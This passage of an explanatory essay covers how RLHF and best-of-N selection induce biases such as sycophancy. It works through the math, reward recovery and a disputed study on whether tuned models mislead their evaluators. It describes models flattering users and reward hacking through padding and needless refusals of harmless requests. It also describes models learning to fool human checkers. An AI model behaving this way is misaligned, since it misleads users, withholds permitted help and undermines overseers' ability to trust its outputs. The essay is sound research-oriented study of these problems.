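# Measuring the biases a training objective induces by comparing differently trained generators

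## What is compared, and what a difference can mean

A generator is a system that produces candidate outputs for a person to read or choose from, such as a language model that drafts letters, a program that proposes molecules, or a social media feed that orders posts. Developers usually train a generator, or select among its outputs, to maximize some quantity, called its objective. Maximizing the objective tends to change other properties of the outputs too. An attribute is a measurable property of an output, such as its length or whether it agrees with the user. When the objective causes a systematic shift in an attribute, whether or not anyone intended it, the generator has an objective-induced bias. One way to find such biases is to measure how the outputs of two differently trained generators differ.

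Suppose a woman mildly supports a planned cycle lane and wants to write to her local council about it. She asks an AI system for five drafts and sends the one she likes best. The drafts have different openings and arguments, but all five sound more certain than she is. She can only compare the drafts with each other, which won't reveal a slant they all share.

Something close to this happens when people write with current AI tools. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to write a paragraph on each of three political propositions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from the person's own rating, notes or text, and the person could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23% of the time, mostly lightly, and preferred the AI paragraph to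 their own in 63% of cases. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing AI was involved. Even after the researchers excluded cases where writers preferred their own text, the AI paragraphs made writers look more extreme (by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale) and more confident (by 7.8) than their own paragraphs did. Most writers had said they did not want to look more extreme. Warning a new group of writers about these shifts had no reliable effect on how often they edited or which version they chose.

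A slant like this can also change the writer's own views. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, gave some of 1,506 participants a writing assistant set up to argue that social media is either good or bad for society. The assistant changed both the opinions in their posts and their answers to a later survey. *Reactive Writers* (2026) proposes that people who write with such an assistant judge and extend the ideas on the screen instead of searching their memory for ideas. Because the researchers chose the slant in both studies, the results concern how a slant affects a writer, not how training produces a slant that nobody chose.

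### How training gives a model its tendencies

A language model gets its habits in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, so it learns to imitate everybody, including people who are wrong. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception held by half of all people, which a model should know about but shouldn't assert in half of its answers on the subject. Developers therefore train the model further, using supervised fine-tuning to teach it from examples of good answers. They often follow this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which tunes the model to score well on human ratings or on a model that predicts those ratings.

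For RLHF the fine-tuned model writes pairs of answers to the same prompts, and human raters mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these marks to give every answer a score. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that a rater's choice depends only on the gap between the two scores r₁ and r₂:

P(rater prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

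Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance. So if raters pick the more confident of two equally accurate answers 73% of the time, a reward model that fits their choices will score the confident one a point higher, although nobody asked for confidence. The developers then train the language model to earn high scores. The score is called a proxy reward because it stands in for the quality people want, and an answer can score higher without being better.

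Whatever model enters a training step is the base model for that step, and the model that comes out is the tuned model. Developers do not let the tuned model chase the score without limit. As Rafailov and colleagues explain, the reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and unrestrained training can also collapse the outputs onto a few high-scoring answers. Training therefore maximizes

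mean reward − (1/β) × KL(tuned ‖ base)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average, over the tuned model's outputs, of the logarithm of (tuned probability ÷ base probability). The number β is the optimization strength: a larger β makes departures from the base cheaper and pushes the model harder toward reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write it this way. Rafailov and colleagues, like many others, use β for the inverse, so a β of 0.1 in their formulas is a β of 10 in this one.

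The ideal solution has a simple form. For any answer y to a given prompt,

tuned(y) ∝ base(y) × exp(β × reward(y))

where ∝ means that one rescales the right-hand side so that the probabilities add up to one. Take a prompt to which the base gives a cautious answer 60% of the time and a confident one 40% of the time, and let the confident answer score one point higher, as in the example of the raters. At β = 1 the weights are 0.6 and 0.4 × 2.72 = 1.09, which puts the confident answer at 64%. At β = 3 it reaches 93%. Raters who leaned 73 to 27 have produced a model that leans 93 to 7.

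The formula also implies that an answer the base model never gives still has zero probability after this kind of tuning. An attribute unrelated to the reward stays as frequent as it was in the base model, so a bias from pretraining can survive tuning unchanged. Shapira and colleagues use the same formula to derive a covariance rule that predicts which attributes will become more common.

Real training only approximates this. Shapira and colleagues present the formula as the answer to an idealized problem, in which the probability of every response can be set freely. PPO, a widely used training algorithm, comes close when it runs near convergence on a flexible enough model. The result also depends on using KL as the penalty. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) studies diffusion models, the type behind many image generators, and compares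 KL with Wasserstein distance, which measures how far outputs have to move. In its example, the base model produces numbers clustered around −2 and +2, and the reward is highest at +2. Under KL, the cluster at +2 gains weight at the expense of the one at −2. Under the Wasserstein penalty, at the paper's settings, the cluster at −2 moves to around 0, where the base rarely produced anything, so the change is no longer a reweighting of what the base already did.

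### Three comparisons

The simplest comparison is between a tuned model and its own base. The two share an architecture, pretraining data and starting weights, so none of these can explain a difference between them. The difference could still come from anything introduced in the tuning step, including the prompts, the raters, the reward model and the number of updates. If the tuned model flatters users more, the reward may be responsible, but so may the new prompts. The choice of base also matters. A raw pretrained model has barely learned to answer requests, and this accounts for much of its difference from a finished assistant. If the base has already gone through supervised fine-tuning, the difference is narrower and comes from the last training step.

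To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers can train two models from the same base, on the same prompts and for the same number of steps, one with reward A (such as human approval) and the other with reward B (such as factual accuracy). Chance aside, any difference between the models then comes from the rewards. But that difference may partly reflect how strongly each reward influences training rather than what it favors, because β and the reward appear in the formula only as a product. If scores under reward A spread twice as widely as those under reward B, A has twice as strong an influence at the same β.

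Researchers can also keep the model fixed and compare outputs with and without an optimization step. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. Other users can see an answer from the same model without this selection step. A feed experiment can similarly keep the available posts the same and change only the ranking rule. In both cases, researchers can assign users to the two versions at random.

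Röttger and colleagues tried this kind of selection to make their AI drafts less extreme. They trained reward models on their readers' ratings, had the AI write several candidates, and used the one predicted to distort the writer's stance least. The shift toward extremity fell from 7.4 points to 3.4. The shift toward confidence also shrank, by 27%, although they had not targeted it, and writers preferred the AI text in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. An objective defined on one attribute therefore changed others. Even this comparison isn't perfectly clean, because part of the change may come from verbalised sampling, the special prompting technique the researchers used to get their candidates, rather than from the selection.

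Many comparisons of models hold much less fixed. In *What's the Difference?*, Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5-turbo for short stories about a day in a doctor's life, then switched to the newer GPT-4o-mini. After the switch, more than 60% of the stories mentioned oatmeal for breakfast. This difference is real, but the models differ in too many ways to attribute it to a training objective.

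### The measured difference, and what cancels in it

Whichever comparison one makes, the measured quantity is the same. For an attribute a,

Δ(a) = mean of a under generator 1 − mean of a under generator 2

For a yes-or-no attribute, the mean is a frequency. If 12% of one model's answers contain a false claim and 10% of the other's do, Δ is 2 percentage points. The two models' prompts have to match, or Δ will partly reflect the difference in prompts.

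Reading a few outputs is a poor substitute for this arithmetic. Language models choose words partly at random, so one model gives different answers to the same prompt, and a reader has to tell that variation from a systematic difference. Hedderich and colleagues showed 50 people two groups of ten very short texts. Fewer than 60% noticed that a doctor's gender differed between the groups, and only 25% noticed that the crops differed between two groups of farm descriptions. The crops were the only systematic difference in the farm texts, but 54% also reported differences that were not there.

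Δ cannot detect anything the two generators have in common, so a Δ of zero means that they are alike on an attribute, not that either is unbiased. If each overstates its certainty in 70% of answers, then Δ = 0.70 − 0.70 = 0, even though both are biased. If the rates are instead 70% and 64%, Δ is 6 points, which correctly measures the difference between the models but greatly underestimates how often either one overstates its certainty.

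Comparing generators can miss the biases they share, and generators have a lot in common. A base model and its tuned version share everything that pretraining put there. Two reward models trained on the same raters' judgments both reflect those raters' preferences. Even rival companies' products can have similar biases. Röttger and colleagues found that Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT all moved readers' impressions in the same direction on 18 of 20 attributes, by an average of 8.8, 8.7 and 8.6 points on a 100-point scale. Someone who compared only Claude with ChatGPT would have missed most of that shift. They would still have found some differences, because the exact sizes varied between models, and might well have mistaken those differences for the whole bias.

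The shift common to all three models was visible because the study's baseline was what the same people had written by themselves. But a human baseline makes causes harder to establish. People and language models differ in many ways, so the gap could come from pretraining, from tuning or from the instructions in the prompt. Röttger and colleagues think optimization for human approval is the most likely cause, which is plausible, but they did not test the models as they were before that optimization. The closer a baseline is to the generator, the easier it is to say what caused a difference, but the more of the total bias it hides.

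### How many outputs a comparison needs

Because outputs vary at random, a small Δ can be an accident of which outputs the researchers happened to draw. The number needed to rule this out depends on the size of the difference. Select Statistics, which offers an online sample-size calculator, gives a standard formula for comparing two frequencies p₁ and p₂:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

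Here n is the number of outputs from each generator. The value z₁ sets the error rate, the risk of declaring a difference where none exists, and z₂ sets the power, the chance of detecting a difference that does exist. For a 5% error rate and 80% power, the table in *Statistical primer* (2018) gives 1.960 and 0.842. To tell 10% from 12%, then,

n = 2.802² × (0.0900 + 0.1056) / 0.02² ≈ 3,840

or about 3,800 outputs per generator. Telling 10% from 11% takes nearly four times as many, because the difference enters the formula squared.

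Researchers who do not know in advance which attribute has changed will want to test many. At a 5% error rate, a hundred tests on two identical generators will produce five false alarms on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so each of 100 attributes has to pass at 0.05/100 = 0.0005. That raises z₁ to about 3.48 and n to about 9,100. Testing a hundred times as many attributes therefore takes less than two and a half times as many outputs. The correction is stricter than necessary when attributes are correlated, as they often are. In the ratings that Röttger and colleagues collected, writers who seemed more extreme also tended to seem more confident (a correlation of 0.60). All 29 of their attributes still passed with a Bonferroni correction.

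The formula assumes independent outputs. A hundred answers to each of 38 prompts also make 3,800 outputs, but they mostly show how the models behave on those 38 prompts, so the analysis has to account for the grouping. Röttger and colleagues did this for their 100-point scales by giving each reader, writer and proposition its own term in the statistical model.

### Two models are not two objectives

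If the researchers collected a million outputs from each model instead of 3,800, the margin of error on Δ would shrink from about 1.4 percentage points to less than 0.1. They would then know almost exactly how these two models differ, but they would know no more about the two objectives, because only one model was trained with each.

Training has its own element of chance. A training seed, the random number that fixes the order of the data and the model's initial weights, can send two runs of one recipe to different places. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, accordingly separate the artifact, meaning the particular trained model, from the procedure that produced it, and when they repeated one recipe with 25 seeds a measure of gender bias came out anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7. So the measured difference has three parts:

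Δ = effect of the objective + luck of the two training runs + luck of the outputs drawn

Sampling more outputs from each generator reduces only the sampling error. If two runs with the same objective typically end up 3 points apart on some attribute, a 2-point gap between runs with different objectives is no evidence about the objectives, however precisely it is measured. With only one run per objective, researchers cannot find out how much runs with the same objective typically differ.

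The same problem arises in medical trials that assign whole groups of people to a treatment. Jamshidi-Naeini, Golzarri-Arroyo and colleagues (2023), in *Only one cluster per condition is an invalid design*, criticized a Thai trial that tested a therapy for older adults with depression using one group per condition. They point out that such a trial leaves zero degrees of freedom for testing the therapy, because its effect cannot be separated from any other difference between the two groups. Recruiting more patients into the same two groups would not have helped. For generators, the equivalent of a new group is a new training run, which takes far more computation than a new output.

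How much variation between training runs matters depends on the question. A company choosing between two finished models needs to know only how those two behave, and it can find out by sampling enough outputs from each. Testing the claim that training on approval makes models overconfident requires several runs per objective, because the claim is about a training procedure. Selection from a fixed model is an easier case, since both sides use the same generator and chance variation in its training cannot create the difference. But if the selector is a reward model trained only once, the result still holds only for that reward model, because another one trained on the same ratings might favour different answers.

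## Sycophancy: which attributes a reward amplifies

With a base model and a reward, researchers can predict which attributes tuning will amplify before training the tuned model. Shapira and colleagues worked out this prediction for sycophancy, a language model's tendency to affirm what a user believes or hints at, even when doing so conflicts with the facts or sound judgment. In one of their examples, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and suggests that the answer is yes. A sycophantic answer tells the user they are basically right, while a corrective one explains that muscle can't turn into fat.

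To measure sycophancy, they score each answer from 0 to 1 for how strongly it endorses the user's stance, whether or not the stance is true. A model's sycophancy is its average score on prompts where the user's stance is false. Other researchers also count excessive praise or uncritical emotional support as sycophancy. However, a model that would have got the question wrong anyway looks sycophantic under this measure when the user happens to suggest the same wrong answer. Comparing a tuned model with its own base removes most of this problem, provided tuning did not change the model's knowledge.

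### The covariance identity

The derivation starts from the formula for the ideal tuned model. With r for the reward and Z for the mean of exp(βr) over the base model's answers to the same prompt, that formula is

tuned(y) = base(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

The mean of an attribute a under the tuned model is therefore a reweighted mean under the base:

mean_tuned(a) = mean_base(a × exp(βr)) / Z

Now subtract the base model's own mean. Since Z is itself mean_base(exp(βr)), putting both terms over Z gives

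Δ(a) = [mean_base(a × exp(βr)) − mean_base(a) × mean_base(exp(βr))] / Z

The expression in brackets is the definition of a covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. So

Δ(a) = Cov_base(a, exp(βr)) / Z

We can estimate every term on the right-hand side from the base model's answers and their scores. The attribute does not have to appear in the reward. If longer answers happen to score higher, the tuned model will write longer answers, even if the raters cared only about completeness.

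When β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the formula reduces to

Δ(a) ≈ β × Cov_base(a, r)

For a yes-or-no attribute that the base shows with frequency p, the exact formula becomes

Δ(a) = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the mean of exp(βr) among answers with the attribute and m₀ is the mean among answers without it.

Suppose the base model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time. Agreeing answers get a reward of 1.0, correcting answers get 0.5, and β is 1. Then m₁ = e^1.0 = 2.718, m₀ = e^0.5 = 1.649, and Z = 0.3 × 2.718 + 0.7 × 1.649 = 1.970. The shift is 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.070 / 1.970 = 0.114, so the tuned model agrees 41.4% of the time. The small-β approximation gives a similar shift of 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.105, or 40.5% agreement. At β = 3 the exact share is 65.8% and the approximation gives 61.5%. At β = 10 the exact share is 98.5%, but the approximation gives an impossible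 135%.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the base model is evenly split and zero when it always does the same thing. Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning hardly amplifies sycophancy on questions where the base model is confident of the answer whatever the user thinks. This holds when tuning is weak. If the base model agrees only 1% of the time and the other numbers stay the same, the share rises to just 1.6% at β = 1. But it reaches 60% at β = 10, so a rare behavior stays rare only if the tuning is weak or the reward gap is small.

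Optimizing harder for a reward can also reverse the direction of the shift. Shapira and colleagues give a construction in which agreeing answers always score 1, while correcting answers nearly always score 0 but occasionally score very high. If one correcting answer in a hundred scores 5, agreeing answers still score far better on average, 1 against 0.05. Starting from a base that agrees 30% of the time, the tuned model agrees 38.9% of the time at β = 0.5, 32.0% at β = 1 and 1.4% at β = 2. As β grows, the exponential gives more weight to the top scores, until the rare high-scoring corrections outweigh everything else. Someone who compared the base with a model tuned at β = 0.5 would conclude that this reward increases sycophancy, while someone who tuned at β = 2 would conclude that it reduces it. A sample of a few dozen base answers could easily contain none of the high-scoring corrections,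 and a prediction made from it would miss the reversal.

More optimization also stops improving quality at some point. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for true quality and trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. Optimizing against the small models improved true quality roughly in proportion to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence from the base. Beyond a K of about log M, more optimization doesn't improve quality and may reduce it. A rewarded attribute can still keep growing, as the agreement share does in the worked example, where it rises to 98.5%.

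### The same effect without training

Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule. Let U be an answer's reward quantile, meaning the share of the base model's answers that score no higher. An answer wins if the other N − 1 all score below it, which happens with probability U^(N−1), and any of the N draws could be the winner. The selection therefore multiplies each answer's base probability by N × U^(N−1), and the same subtraction as before gives

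Δ(a) = N × Cov_base(a, U^(N−1))

This formula is exact, unlike the one for tuning. Its proof assumes that no two answers tie, so the example, which has only two reward values, needs ties broken at random. The quantiles of the agreeing answers are then spread evenly between 0.7 and 1, and those of the correcting answers between 0 and 0.7. For N = 2 the covariance is 0.105 and the shift is 0.21, which raises agreement from 30% to 51%. A direct calculation confirms this, since the user sees a correction only if both candidates are corrections, which has probability 0.7² = 0.49. Agreement reaches 76% with four candidates and 99.7% with sixteen.

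Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores. If agreeing answers scored 0.501 instead of 1.0, best-of-N would shift agreement by the same amount, but tuning at β = 1 would barely shift it. Two products that use the same reward model, one for selection and the other for tuning, can therefore differ a lot in how sycophantic they are. In practice, the scores of agreeing and correcting answers overlap, which makes the contrast smaller.

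### Reward gaps in real reward models

Shapira and colleagues checked whether public reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions from SycophancyEval, which draws on question sets such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, in versions where the user pressures the model. In some, the user suggests an answer but admits to being unsure. In others, the user objects to an answer the model has already given and asks whether it is sure. A language model wrote 128 answers to each prompt, 64 when instructed to support the user's stance and 64 when instructed to put accuracy first. Three reward models trained on human comparisons then scored the answers: DeBERTa-v3 (about 0.4 billion parameters), an OpenLLaMA model (3 billion) and Beaver-7B.

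On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average than the correcting ones. The rate was similar across the question sets and the three reward models, and slightly higher when the user objected to an earlier answer. The largest reward model did no better than the smallest. A reward model with no preference would score the agreeing answers higher on about half the prompts, so all three favoured correction overall.

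The 30–40% figure is rough for several reasons. With 64 answers on each side, chance can flip the sign of any gap smaller than about a third of the spread in scores. The two instructions also changed more than agreement. The researchers acknowledge that answers written to support the user may sound warmer or more assertive, and they did not control for length or sentiment, so the gap may partly reflect style. Some prompts also don't contain a false belief, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

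The second experiment tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimization. Shapira and colleagues split the prompts by the sign of the gap, then ran best-of-N selection on answers from a different model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that had gone through supervised fine-tuning only. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. Part of this result is close to guaranteed, because the same reward model measured the gap and chose the answers. But the experiment also shows that a gap measured on answers written to instruction carries over to answers that another model writes without that instruction.

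They also compared the fine-tuned Llama with a version further trained by reinforcement learning, which was more sycophantic. This is slightly at odds with the first experiment, where the rewards favoured correction on most prompts. It is still consistent with the theory, because the overall shift depends on the size of the gaps as well as their signs, so a minority of prompts with large gaps can outweigh the rest. But the researchers used existing models, did not choose the reward that trained the second one, and had only a single training run to examine. The selection results are much better evidence about the effect of a reward, since only N changes.

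### What raters contribute

A reward model learns its gap from the raters' choices. If raters prefer agreeing answer 1 to correcting answer 0 with probability P, solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the difference in scores gives

ln(P / (1 − P)) = r₁ − r₀

Over all such mixed pairs, the mean reward gap therefore equals the raters' average log-odds of preferring agreement. The gap of 0.5 in the worked example corresponds to raters who choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. Balancing the number of users on each side of an issue does not remove the gap, because the reward model can still learn to reward agreement if raters favour whichever side the user has taken.

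The average log-odds can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each win 60% of their comparisons with corrections, and the tenth wins only 2%. Raters then prefer agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds is slightly negative (−0.02), and gentle tuning would reduce sycophancy. The share of comparisons that agreement wins is therefore not enough to predict whether tuning will increase sycophancy. These relations assume unlimited data and a reward model that can fit the raters' preferences. When preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry form, even a positive average log-odds can accompany a negative gap.

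Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters much, sycophancy should be worse when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it.

Direct measurements of preference data show a modest and uneven preference for agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports a gap in favour of agreement of 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers played the part of users, and 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where real users voted between models. In a third dataset, Community Alignment, the gap was only 1.5 points. Preferred and rejected answers differed only slightly in inappropriate agreement. The paper argues that this weakens the simple explanation that raters generally like agreement and models learn to flatter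 them. It suggests a subtler one, in which most users in the data are right, so rewarding answers that validate them is correct, but the model may still learn that agreement is rewarded in general.

Optimization multiplies even a small tilt toward agreement. If raters preferred agreement 55% of the time, the reward gap would be only 0.2. At β = 10, a common setting in practice, that gap would raise a model's agreement rate from 30% to about 76%. A weak preference can therefore have a large effect if the tilt is present on the prompts that matter and training gets anywhere near the ideal solution.

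Sycophancy can also grow without any rater favouring it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) follows the open 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 through its training stages. Sycophantic agreement more than doubled during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, and then held steady through the final reinforcement learning. Most of the rise came from pairs in which one model wrote the preferred answers and another wrote the rejected ones. Training on these pairs alone produced even more sycophancy than the full dataset, while pairs judged by a GPT model produced less than half the effect. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates predicted how sycophantic the trained model became, so the difference between the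 writers had in effect become the training objective.

### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false stance. They ask for the tuned model that stays as close as possible (in KL divergence) to the ordinary one while agreeing no more often than the base, and show that the smallest sufficient penalty for a given prompt is

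λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀))

In the worked example this penalty is exactly 0.5, which lowers the reward of agreeing answers to that of correcting ones. The tuned model then agrees 30% of the time, as the base model does. The penalty stops tuning from adding sycophancy but doesn't remove what the base model already had. Because a separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, the paper also derives a version with one shared λ, which keeps agreement at the base level on average.

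They have not tested the proposal in training, but they cite earlier work in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting an agreement score. The proposal is difficult to apply in practice because developers need to know which prompts contain a false stance, and they need a detector that recognizes agreement even when the model expresses it through selective framing. Training against an imperfect detector teaches the model to agree in ways that the detector misses.

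### Running the formula backwards

So far the reward was known and the formula predicted the tuned model. Someone auditing a finished product has the opposite problem, with two models to compare and no access to the reward. Taking logarithms of the formula for the tuned model gives

ln(tuned(y) / base(y)) = β × r(y) − ln Z

Since Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, the log-ratio of the two probabilities equals β × reward up to a constant. In the worked example, the log-ratio is ln(0.414/0.300) = 0.322 for agreeing answers and ln(0.586/0.700) = −0.178 for correcting ones. The two log-ratios differ by 0.5, the difference in reward. DPO relies on the same identity, and researchers call the log-ratio, multiplied by a fixed coefficient, the model's implicit reward.

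The log-ratio can reveal what training rewarded even when the model's outputs show no sign of it. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained a small model on pairs of routes through a network of points, where the preferred route visited every point once and returned to the start. The log-ratio identified the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, but the model never generated a correct route itself.

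The same study shows that implicit rewards depend heavily on exact wording. Razin and colleagues trained six language models both as implicit reward models and as ordinary ones, which compute a score from the model's internal representation of the answer. The implicit versions usually ranked paraphrased or translated answers less accurately than the ordinary ones, but did as well or better on new subjects such as mathematics and code. The log-ratio of a single sentence is therefore poor evidence about an attribute like agreement, and an auditor would have to average over many ways of agreeing and correcting.

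Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, avoid working with the probabilities directly and train a separate network to recover the reward. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. For each prompt they collect one answer from the tuned model and four from the base, shuffle them, and train the network to pick out the tuned model's answer. The network gives every answer a score R and turns the scores into probabilities:

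P(answer i came from the tuned model) = exp(Rᵢ) / sum of exp(R) over all five answers

By Bayes' rule, the odds that answer i and not answer j came from the tuned model are [tuned(i)/base(i)] ÷ [tuned(j)/base(j)]. A network that predicts this as accurately as possible must therefore score each answer by its log-ratio, plus some constant for the prompt. Given one agreeing and one correcting answer from the worked example, it would assign a 62% probability that the agreeing one came from the tuned model. The method needs only samples from the two models, so it would also work on a product that doesn't expose its probabilities, as long as its base model is available too.

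Beigi and colleagues tested the method with five existing reward models. They started from a Llama-2-7B model after supervised fine-tuning, tuned it with each reward in turn, and recovered a reward from about 50,000 sets of answers. The recovered and true rewards had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 and gave the higher score to the same answer in 84–88% of pairs. The team then trained a new model from the same base on the recovered reward. GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers to those of the originally tuned model 46–49% of the time, close to the 50% expected of identical models.

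This is good evidence that the log-ratio carries information about the reward, at least when training follows the standard recipe. But the recovery is less complete than the win rates suggest. In one comparison, the retrained model regained 94% of the improvement in reward but closed only about half of the KL divergence from the original tuned model, which was 0.046 for the base model and 0.024 for the retrained model.

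Beigi and colleagues look for unwanted incentives by breaking the recovered reward into parts. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents another network's internal activity using a few features at a time, so that each answer's score becomes a sum of contributions from interpretable features. They then look for features that contribute unusually much to examples of reward hacking, which are answers that score well by exploiting a flaw in the reward. In a model whose reward favoured length, they found 22 such features, including ones for elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. In an overcautious model, they found 19, for refusals, hedging and stock safety phrases.

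These features also identified individual hacked answers. A hacking score based on them ranked a random hacked answer above a random ordinary one 86–91% of the time, compared with 68–72% for the original proxy reward. The abstract's claim of more than 90% precision looks overstated, since precision averaged over all detection thresholds was 78–84%. Retraining with a penalty on the suspicious features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while the model refused harmful requests about as often as before. Beigi and colleagues did not test the method on sycophancy. The first step, recovering the reward, needs no labelled examples of hacking, but tracing a bias to features takes 100 to 500 of them, so an auditor has to suspect the bias first.

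### Several rewards for one model

This analysis assumes that training reached the ideal solution. If the developers in the worked example had stopped when the model agreed 36% of the time, the log-ratios would have differed by 0.27, and an auditor would have inferred about half the true reward gap. A log-ratio can also be computed for any two models, whether or not a reward was involved, so a model fine-tuned on sea shanties would yield an implicit reward for sea shanties. Similarly, a tendency that arose by chance in a training run would look like something the developers had rewarded. An auditor therefore needs to know how the models were trained to justify interpreting the log-ratio as a reward.

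Even at the ideal solution, different rewards can lead to the same tuned model. *IR³* includes a proof that adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt does not change the model. The recovered reward can therefore rank two answers to one question but cannot show whether training rewarded answers about medicine more than answers about football. The reward's scale is also undetermined. A reward gap of 0.5 at β = 1 produces the same model as a gap of 0.05 at β = 10, so an auditor cannot tell a strong incentive from a weak one that the developers pursued hard. Earlier work on recovering rewards from language models, including *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), also describes this lack of a unique answer as a central difficulty. *Learning from Failures* (2025) tries to narrow the choice by focusing more on failures in the preference data, which adds constraints to the fit but still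 does not recover the developers' reward from the model.

The recovered reward also describes how training changed the model, not how the resulting model behaves. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the tuned model's preference between two answers is the base model's preference plus β times the difference in reward. In the worked example, the reward favours agreement, yet the tuned model still corrects the user 58.6% of the time because the base model favoured correction so strongly. Conversely, a model can remain highly sycophantic after training on a reward that favours correction. An auditor who wants to know how a product behaves therefore has to measure its outputs as well.

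The hardest ambiguity in finding biases is which attribute the reward favors. Suppose the base model always sounds warm when it agrees with a user and cold when it corrects one. A reward for agreement and a reward for warmth would then produce the same tuned model, so no number of samples from the base and tuned models could show which reward was used. An auditor could write cold agreements and warm corrections by hand and score them with the recovered reward. But the reward network was never trained on such answers, so its scores would depend on how it happens to generalize.

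## Do tuned models mislead their evaluators? A disputed before-and-after study

Researchers can measure an answer's length, or how much it agrees with the user, from the text alone. Whether an answer misleads people also depends on who reads it, so researchers need readers to judge the answers and an independent record of which answers are right. They can then treat the readers' error rate as an attribute of the generator and compare it before and after tuning.

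Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, made this comparison for models that answer reading questions and models that write programs. After RLHF, people approved more of the models' outputs and accepted wrong ones much more often, although the outputs were hardly any more likely to be correct. Wen and colleagues concluded that standard RLHF can teach a model to mislead its evaluators without anyone intending it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reviewed the code and reran part of the training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they argue that much of the effect may come from faults in the experiment.

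### Correctness, approval and proxy reward

The study scores every output in three ways. Correctness is whether the output is right. Human approval is whether a person with limited time judges it right. The proxy reward approximates human approval and is easier to obtain. Developers usually see only approval and the proxy, because establishing correctness takes experts and time.

Wen and colleagues expected the proxy to inherit the weaknesses of the people it imitates, such as being swayed by rhetoric. But a language model trained on the proxy won't necessarily fool people, because it is trained against the proxy rather than its eventual evaluators, and many tricks that work on a proxy are obvious to a person. In an earlier case that Wen and colleagues cite, a summarizer trained on a word-overlap score learned to write summaries that people could barely read.

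The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Each question has four answers, and three to five people working without a time limit had settled which was correct. Wen and colleagues kept the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose between them and argue for its choice. The programming task used APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

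Both base models had 7 billion parameters and had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. The reading model was a Llama 2 fine-tuned on 531 example answers with arguments, and the programming model was a DeepSeek-Coder fine-tuned on 2,148 solutions. The comparison therefore covers only the last step, in which Wen and colleagues tuned each model with PPO.

They tuned the reading model separately with two reward models: a task-specific one trained on 8,525 human judgments of answers to QuALITY questions, and a general one trained on 38,716 user votes in Chatbot Arena.

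For programming, Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot study of how people check code. Participants wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. This reward approximated the verdicts of hurried evaluators fairly well. Its correlation with them was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two evaluators' verdicts and 0.49 between true correctness and the verdicts.

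### Measuring evaluator error

For each task, Wen and colleagues drew 250 questions and had people judge the outputs of the base and tuned models. The reading evaluators were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. With the passage in front of them, they had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. The researchers had hired more people for both groups but dropped those who did badly in a trial round, including readers who agreed blindly with the model. No evaluator knew which model had written an output or saw the same question twice.

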